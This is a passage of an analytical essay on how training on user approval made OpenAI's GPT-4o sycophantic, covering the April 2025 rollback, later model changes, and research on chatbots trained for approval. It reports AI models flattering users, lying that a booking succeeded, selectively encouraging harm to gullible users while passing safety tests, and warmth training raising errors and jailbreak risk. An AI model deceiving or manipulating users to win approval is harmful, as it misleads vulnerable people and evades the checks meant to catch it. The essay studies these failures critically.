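In post-training, OpenAI first shows a model examples of good answers, then scores the model's own answers and trains it toward the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behavior.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

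Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan. The combined score is a weighted average of the main reward, which is higher for the honest answer, and the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is higher for the flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
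| Thumbs reward | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score, thumbs weight 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined score, thumbs weight 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Combined score, thumbs weight 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors honest answers when the thumbs reward has less than a third of the weight, and flattering answers when it has more. If one team raises the weight from 20% to 30% and another separately makes a change with the same effect, each can test its own change and find nothing wrong. Together, the changes push the weight above a third, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its early assessment. The company had separately tested improvements to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, and each had looked beneficial, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

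The A/B test was badly suited to catching this mistake. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to earn users' approval, then tested it by measuring that approval. A model that had learned to exploit people's weakness for praise would easily pass such a test and outscore a more honest model. Only the vibe check used a standard other than user approval.

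### "Local user preference optimization"

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences since before its release. Most of what is known about this comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the model.

Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers, and OpenAI used the choices in a method it called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One of the people involved told Schechner and colleagues that you train a language model to match users' preferences, then "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

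Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way scored barely higher on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. GPT-4o also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on it described the increase as "like a 'wow' bump", beyond mere statistical significance.

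That is the most direct evidence that training on user signals paid off commercially, but it comes from one unnamed person who gave no figures. It also concerns GPT-4o in general, not HH, which was available for only a few days. GPT-4o could handle audio and images as well as text, which may have attracted people regardless of its tone. Still, other people involved in the training later told The Wall Street Journal that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025 (*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, 2026).

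People may like a model more even though it is no better at science, and that isn't necessarily bad for them. Someone who wants help with a difficult email may benefit more from a clear, warm answer than from better physics. But a side-by-side choice records only which answer a person preferred at that moment, so it can't separate helpful warmth from unhelpful flattery. Schechner and colleagues report that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because GPT-4o had been so popular.

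Consumer revenue wasn't the only reason to keep training on user preferences. OpenAI watched its LM Arena ranking closely, and a lab that sold only to businesses might also want to be first on a well-known leaderboard. Training on what people prefer in side-by-side comparisons helps a model rank higher, whether or not those people subscribe.

### The return to a version that also flattered

OpenAI monitored how people used HH over the weekend after its release, and by Sunday had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The teams working on ChatGPT met that day in an improvised war room in San Francisco and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that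 users liked.

OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. The company described it as more balanced, which was true relative to HH, but Altman had acknowledged that recent updates, of which GG was one, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions.

Restoring GG is in some ways a better test of OpenAI's priorities than releasing HH, because by then everyone involved knew the model was too flattering. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version but chose not to. The reported reason was the model's abilities, not how often people came back, so the choice doesn't show that OpenAI based its decision on usage figures. But it does show that OpenAI accepted a known risk to users to keep a better product, even as it withdrew HH for a more obvious case of the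 same problem.

GG probably mattered more to vulnerable users than HH did, because it was available for much longer. In March, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behavior "on our radar". The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, later sued over conversations that also began in March. HH had not yet been released, so it can't have caused this early behavior.

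OpenAI made a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025, but paying users could still choose GPT-4o until the company withdrew it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). At that point, GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also cites SpiralBench, an outside benchmark, as evidence that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials in internal meetings gave the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's harms as one reason for withdrawing it.

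The public reaction therefore worked much better against HH than against GG. HH's flattery was obvious enough to become a joke and lasted only a few days, while GG's milder flattery, which many people enjoyed, remained the default for months. This fits the argument that consumer companies protect users to keep their trust, but only from harms that users notice.

### OpenAI's two explanations

On April 29, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from flattery and let more users try updates before release. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than short-term approval, but users who depend on a chatbot may also report being highly satisfied.

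The software developer Simon Willison found that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one on May 2, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI admitted in the later post that its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the process either.

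Before this, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checked for catastrophic risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It measured some other kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. HH could therefore pass every test that could block its release and still praise a user's terrible idea.

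OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on staff's judgment alone if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. In terms of Holmström and Milgrom's model, OpenAI promised to measure the neglected task and not to let a strong result on the measured task automatically determine whether a model launched.

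Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI kept the promise. By the end of July 2025, the company had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification, according to Georgetown Law. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. But it still used the feedback, and in December Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals".

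A researcher described the danger of models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval" in 2021, and Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. By 2025, tests were publicly available, as Georgetown Law points out. They might not have caught HH, since much of the early research measured whether models agreed with a user's stated opinions, and a model can praise a cereal cafe and still score acceptably on questions about politics. But they would at least have given OpenAI a measure of sycophancy to compare with the A/B results.

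OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Adler, who had left the company by then, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have released a model whose goals were so clearly not the ones the company wanted. His criticism also applies, in a limited way, to catastrophic risk. OpenAI trained a model that did not follow its written guidelines and released it without recognizing this, which is a reason to doubt how well the company could control and check its models' behavior, whoever its customers were. It isn't evidence that user feedback weakened the tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

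### Did a commercial metric override a safety warning?

The episode can be read as OpenAI putting a commercial metric ahead of a safety warning, or as OpenAI unintentionally leaving a gap in its measurements and closing it within days.

OpenAI's own account largely supports the first reading. The company admits that expert testers had doubts, that it knew about them before the launch, and that it released HH because users had responded well, so none of these points depends on an anonymous source. OpenAI doesn't admit that the testers warned about safety. It says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But the three employees who described the Slack channel remember a discussion about sycophancy.

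Both accounts may be accurate. Staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without including it in a formal test report, in which case the decision-makers may have seen only a vague complaint. If they had read the channel, "felt slightly off" understates the warning they ignored. The claim that HH did better on daily return comes from the four unnamed employees, and OpenAI doesn't mention it. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests looked at usage patterns, among other things. The company has therefore confirmed that users' reactions decided the launch, but not that retention did.

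The speed of the withdrawal is the best evidence for the second reading. OpenAI dropped HH within days, even though it had the best results of any candidate, and explained in unusual detail how the mistake had happened. A company that cared only about return visits would have been tempted to wait for the jokes to die down. Ordinary error also seems to have been part of the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, said that HH had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

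But the gap in measurement was less accidental than a faulty system prompt. OpenAI started tracking return visits in early 2023. More than two years later, its release process had no sycophancy test, although its own rules forbade sycophancy, a competitor had a test, and some of its staff had warned about the training method. The company was working on a test, but it had measurements that helped the product grow long before it had any that might hold it back, which is what the hypothesis about consumer revenue predicts.

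The two readings are therefore partly compatible. The release of HH is good evidence that, at least once in a matter of user harm, OpenAI gave users' measured approval more weight than an objection with no metrics behind it. The evidence linking that decision to money is weaker, because no source describes anyone mentioning subscriptions or revenue when the company decided to release HH. A product team that believed users know what they want could have made the same choice.

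Internal records could settle some of this. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The Slack messages would show what the testers warned about before April 25 and who read those warnings. The A/B results would show how much more often people came back to HH, and any notes from the launch decision would show whether anyone discussed that number. It isn't publicly known who approved the release.

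## Experiments on training chatbots for user approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders can't trace the model's flattery to any one of them. Researchers who train a model themselves can change only the reward and compare the model before and after. Most have used small models and simulated users. They have usually found that training for approval makes a model less honest, or worse for some users, but the size of the effect varies widely.

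### Manipulating the users it works on

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model toward the well-rated answers and away from the badly rated ones, collected new ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

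The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. In one, the model acted as a therapist to people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, it tried to book travel for users who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The other two covered advice on risky choices and questions about politics.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant falsely told users it had bought their ticket, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the training unintentionally rewarded lying, and the model learned to stop mentioning errors.

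In this first version, every user rewarded the bad behavior. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users approving of harmful encouragement. The prompts included background on each user, which portrayed this 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% sensible advice. It could still pick them out when their background didn't mention gullibility but differed from other users' in some other way.

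### How an average hides the harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are easily swayed, and each asks for advice once (these numbers are invented).

| Harmful answers | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the 200 easily swayed users | 6 (3%) | 120 (60%) |
| To the other 9,800 users | 294 (3%) | 98 (1%) |
| To all users | 300 (3.0%) | 218 (2.2%) |

The overall rate of harmful answers falls by more than a quarter, so the training looks like a safety improvement, but the easily swayed users get twenty times as many harmful answers as before. An A/B test of approval would also favor the new model, since both groups like its answers better. A standard safety test might miss the problem because its questions contain no clues about who is asking, so the model would answer as it does for the other 9,800 users.

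The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% swayable users scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. To find this kind of harm, a lab has to measure the model's behavior toward vulnerable users separately or inspect conversations like the ones it trained on, and outsiders need the lab's data to do either.

The experiment used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority would need to give feedback like this for the problem to arise, which seems plausible. But the simulated minority rewarded bad advice much more consistently than real people would, and a lab would combine thumbs-up clicks with other rewards. A commercial model might therefore learn the same behavior more slowly, or not at all.

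### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the ones the majority preferred. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

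| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with false claims, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were under two percentage points. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media.

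Two exceptions complicate the argument that approval and honesty conflict. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, so the gain in persuasion was not limited to the simulated audience.

### What flattery does to people

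*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

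In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling readers that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

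The flattery in the experiment was realistic, since the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. On average, 11 widely used models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had found the writer at fault.

The experiment's weak point is that it had no neutral version of the chatbot for comparison. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. People evidently prefer hearing that they are right to hearing that they are wrong, but they might like a fair, tactful answer just as much as flattery. If so, a lab could remove the flattery without losing many users. The evidence that users would come back is also limited to what participants said after a single conversation.

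Three years earlier, the chatbot company Chai had measured whether users actually came back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using people's behavior in past conversations to train a second model that predicted how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the second model rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

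Any consumer business would find retention gains that large hard to ignore, though Chai's users came to chat for fun and probably responded more to engaging replies than someone fixing a spreadsheet would. Chai's tests measured whether users came back, but not whether the more engaging replies were worse for them. Cheng and colleagues did measure harm, but not whether users actually came back. Testing the hypothesis about consumer revenue requires measuring both in the same experiment.

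### Warmth and factual errors

A model can become less truthful even if nobody rewards it for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer tone while keeping the facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

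The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often, on average, than the originals. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four sets of questions ran from 4.9 to 8.6 points. The gap grew with users who might most need an accurate answer, to 11.9 points when they said they were sad and to 11 when they stated a false belief along with the question.

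Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than retraining in general, was probably the cause. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed the problem, because four of the five warm models scored about the same on them as before. Commercial labs use more elaborate training, though, and could reward accuracy as well as warmth.

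Warmth may also matter for catastrophic risk. The warm models still refused harmful requests on a standard test, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training for warmth made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful output. This is one of the few ways pleasing consumers could directly increase the risk of large-scale misuse. The effect would matter most at a lab that relied on the model's own refusals, with no separate filter for dangerous requests.

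### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two studies of heavy ChatGPT use that OpenAI's safety staff had before the April update.

The first study looked at people already using ChatGPT's voice mode. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from very heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but they and the other respondents gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of either group saw it as one. The study also used software to scan conversations for emotional content, which was concentrated in a small share of users. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users it tracked rarely or never showed most of the signs of such content, but a few showed signs in more than half of their conversations.

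In the second study, a randomized trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. The 981 who finished answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

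On average, people were less lonely at the end but also socialized less. The heaviest users had less social contact, more emotional dependence and more compulsive use than the others.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether heavy use left less time for friends or people with few friends turned to the chatbot. Something else, such as a breakup in the second week, might also have both reduced someone's social life and left them with more evenings to chat.

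In the trial, people who were less social at the start later used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09. Heavy use also predicted less social contact at the end even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting levels, so loneliness at the start can't be the whole explanation. Events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week, could still explain the link, since they wouldn't show up in starting scores. The link was also weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation.

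In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, and found that neither had a main effect on people's outcomes. Finding out whether heavy use causes harm would require asking a randomly chosen group to use the chatbot less. A group that used no chatbot, which this trial lacked, would also help.

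*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a later month-long experiment that varied how eager the chatbot was to form a relationship. The more eager versions put people in a slightly better mood, but this advantage shrank with each session, and the experiment detected no effect on emotional or social health after a month. People stayed attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that heavy use of AI companions at the start of the study did not directly predict lower well-being later, though there was a very small indirect link through continued heavy use.

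Given these results, a month with a warm chatbot is unlikely to do much damage to the average person. It could still harm a small minority, like the 200 easily swayed users in the example, while barely changing the average.

### Ways to reduce the trade-off

Approval may be a better training signal than the simulations suggest, depending on whom a lab asks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

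The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one. A lab could therefore reduce flattery by choosing its raters carefully and giving more weight to cases where the user is mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, did not test this by training a model on the corrected data.

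Training can make a chatbot more flattering even when the average preference for flattery is weak. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Training pulls a model toward those answers, so a lab that checks only the average preference could miss the problem.

Williams and colleagues had a second model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant, whose lies were now being filtered out, began steering people away from making a booking. Adding ordinary safety examples was less effective. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful, although its scores on public safety tests improved. Human experts might catch more harmful conversations than the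 small model that did the reviewing, but they would cost far more.

A lab could also ask for ratings later. A traveler who wrongly believes a chatbot has booked a flight will give it a thumbs-up, but not after finding out at the airport that there is no booking, so a delayed rating would remove the reward for lying. Delayed ratings would work less well against flattery, because someone whom a chatbot has convinced that they were right in an argument may be just as pleased with its advice a week later.

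Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching models to disagree warmly, using examples such as skilled therapists' responses. Cheung and Yang tried a related approach, rewriting training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies. They report that this reduced the safety problem in tests on four models.

Commercial models differ widely in how much they flatter users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. GPT-4o Mini is smaller and older, so this is not a fair comparison of the two companies, but it shows that a lab can sell a capable model that rarely gives in to users.

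The 13% difference in people's stated wish to return suggests that making a model less flattering has a commercial cost. The many ties in the preference data and the fading mood advantage of relationship-seeking chatbots suggest that this cost may be small, or may shrink with time. A consumer lab could test whether a less flattering version actually keeps its users by running an A/B test for several months.

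### Judging a company by its models

These experiments make it harder to infer a company's priorities from its products. If training for user approval can produce manipulation that nobody intended, a lab whose chatbot flatters or misleads people may have careless managers, or it may have relied on an average score that hid the problem.

The experiments support a link between training chatbots for user approval and harm, but they don't show that consumer revenue is to blame, because they don't examine why a company chose to train for approval. Travel companies buy booking assistants and retailers buy sales copy, and a lab that sold only to these businesses could train on the same kind of feedback.

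In November 2024, Williams and colleagues published a warning about training chatbots on users' thumbs-up ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that it had trained partly on such ratings. It isn't public whether the update's designers had read the paper. OpenAI had also helped run, and then published, a trial with unwelcome findings about its heaviest users, which a company indifferent to those users would have had little reason to do. But it was much slower to act on the findings than to publish them.

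## ChatGPT from August 2025: usage targets, lawsuits and safer models

By summer 2025 OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could harm some of its users, but not how many. Its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet look for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

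OpenAI had started working on the problem before any of these families sued. In the spring it raised an internal alarm over sycophancy, called a "code orange", which gives a problem extra staff and attention. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users, and some colleagues came to him afterward with stories about their own relatives and friends. The biggest change reached users in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

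### GPT-5's reception and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on August 7, 2025, describing it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's condition, instead of just recommending a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found a clear improvement, except when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

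Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. One told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate". Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He also said OpenAI would consider how many people used the model in deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

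OpenAI therefore decided how long to keep offering the model based on its popularity, even though the company knew the model was too flattering. It may have restored the model only for paying users because it feared cancellations. Other possible reasons are that running a second large model uses scarce computing power, which subscribers help pay for, and that the paywall kept most users on the safer model.

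The protest also weakens the argument that consumer companies protect users to keep their trust, because the unhappiest customers in August 2025 wanted the more flattering model back.

### Estimates of how many users were in distress

After GPT-5's release, Heidecke's team analyzed a sample of conversations, and OpenAI published the results in October. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a given week, 0.07% of users had conversations that might point to psychosis or mania, and another measure suggested that 0.15% were unusually attached to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

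These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some of any 800 million people will have a psychotic or manic episode in a given week. A comparison with an earlier period would help, but OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and for warning that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

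Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07%, because far more people are prone to delusions than show signs of them in any one week. A flattering chatbot could therefore affect many more people than those already showing signs.

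Also in October, OpenAI said it had changed GPT-5 so that 65% fewer of its responses fell short of the company's guidelines for conversations about mental health. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and judged the responses itself, so the figure is stronger evidence that the company worked on the problem than that it reduced harm.

### Alarms over sycophancy, growth and Google

OpenAI raised three internal alarms about ChatGPT in 2025, and only the first was about safety. The table combines accounts from Hill and Valentino-DeVries and from Schechner and colleagues.

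| Date | Alarm | Reason | What managers asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | Code orange | Sycophancy | More work on understanding and fixing it |
| October 2025 | Code orange | Competition for users | Faster growth, including 5% more daily users by the end of the year |
| December 2025 | Code red | Google's gains | A better ChatGPT, with "better use of user signals" as the top priority |

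Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, raised the alarm in October in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that included the 5% goal.

Turley's message is the closest thing in OpenAI's known records to Anna Stepanov's memo at Facebook, since it links a safer product to a shortfall in use. But it is weaker evidence. Stepanov recorded that Zuckerberg would reject a particular fix if it reduced engagement, while Turley didn't ask staff to give up a safety measure in the parts of his message that have been reported. People may also have found GPT-5 dull for reasons unrelated to safety, such as shorter answers.

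OpenAI could still meet a goal for daily users while more of them came to harm. Suppose a warmer version raised weekly users by 5%, from 800 million to 840 million, and the share showing signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10% (both increases are invented). The number of people showing those signs would grow from 560,000 to 840,000. A dashboard of active users would show the 40 million gained but not the additional 280,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania. To detect that increase and act on it, OpenAI would have to keep running the kind of analysis that Heidecke's team did and give the result some weight in decisions.

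In his code red memo of December 1, Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and work on ChatGPT. He wanted OpenAI to make better use of user signals so that it would be "at the top of things like LM arena", the public leaderboard on which GPT-4o had done well. He also wanted more personalization, in which ChatGPT draws on a user's earlier conversations. Some doctors and victims' advocates think that feature worsened some users' mental health problems.

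The memo came seven months after OpenAI admitted that rewards based on thumbs-up ratings had helped make its model flatter people. A spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances user feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing" to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

Later models give that reply some support. In February 2026, GPT-4o was still OpenAI's most sycophantic model. In May, OpenAI introduced a new default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and said it asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, which can prolong a conversation. But the model also drew more on past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts, which could increase people's reliance on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. OpenAI had therefore added the requested personalization without an obvious return to the flattery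 of April 2025.

Competition is the simplest explanation for the October and December alarms, because managers cited it both times. Google's Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store, and Google's Gemini 3 model then passed OpenAI's on LM Arena. But how a lab responds to pressure from a rival depends on what it sells. A lab that sold only to businesses might have pursued better coding or lower prices, but it would have had little reason to set a target for daily users.

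The code red also delayed OpenAI's work on advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Delaying ads suggests that Altman cared more about keeping users than about quick revenue. For at least a few weeks, the push for consumers also took staff away from agents, which raise more concern about catastrophic risk than chatbots do because they are harder to control.

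### Executives from social media companies

After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many from technology companies whose products compete for users' time. The most senior was Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app at Meta and took charge of OpenAI's products in August 2025. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had led Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. Both pressed OpenAI to put more resources into ChatGPT, while its researchers prioritized more advanced models. OpenAI denies that the two aims conflict.

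OpenAI began tracking return visits in 2023 and was training GPT-4o on users' choices by early 2024, before either of these executives had joined, so they don't seem to have brought its focus on usage with them from Facebook. Simo's reported requests were also fairly ordinary. She wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, and wanted people to discover features it already had. Her arrival may still have strengthened the side of the company that watched usage.

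### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had built what they liked about it into newer models. Users could now pick a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the model's harms were also difficult to contain, a reason for the removal that OpenAI did not give publicly.

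Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the figure would be at least 800,000. The percentage looks small partly because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. A group of 100,000 would be 0.2% of the 50 million consumer subscribers that OpenAI reported that February, and 800,000 would be 1.6%.

Some users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o. Thousands of messages about it came in during his live interview on a podcast, and some users built their own versions through the developer service, where the model was still available. Users complained that GPT-5.2, the newest model, was cold and that its guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said that some users might grieve for the model as they would for a friend, and that a friendly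 chatbot can help isolated people practice social skills.

OpenAI did not give in this time, which shows it was willing to upset some of its most attached customers, though few were left by then. It had kept a model with known problems on sale for six months and, as Altman had said it would, withdrew it once hardly anyone was choosing it. A company that put the risk first would have been more worried about the small group of people who could not bear to stop using the model.

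### Erotic content for adults

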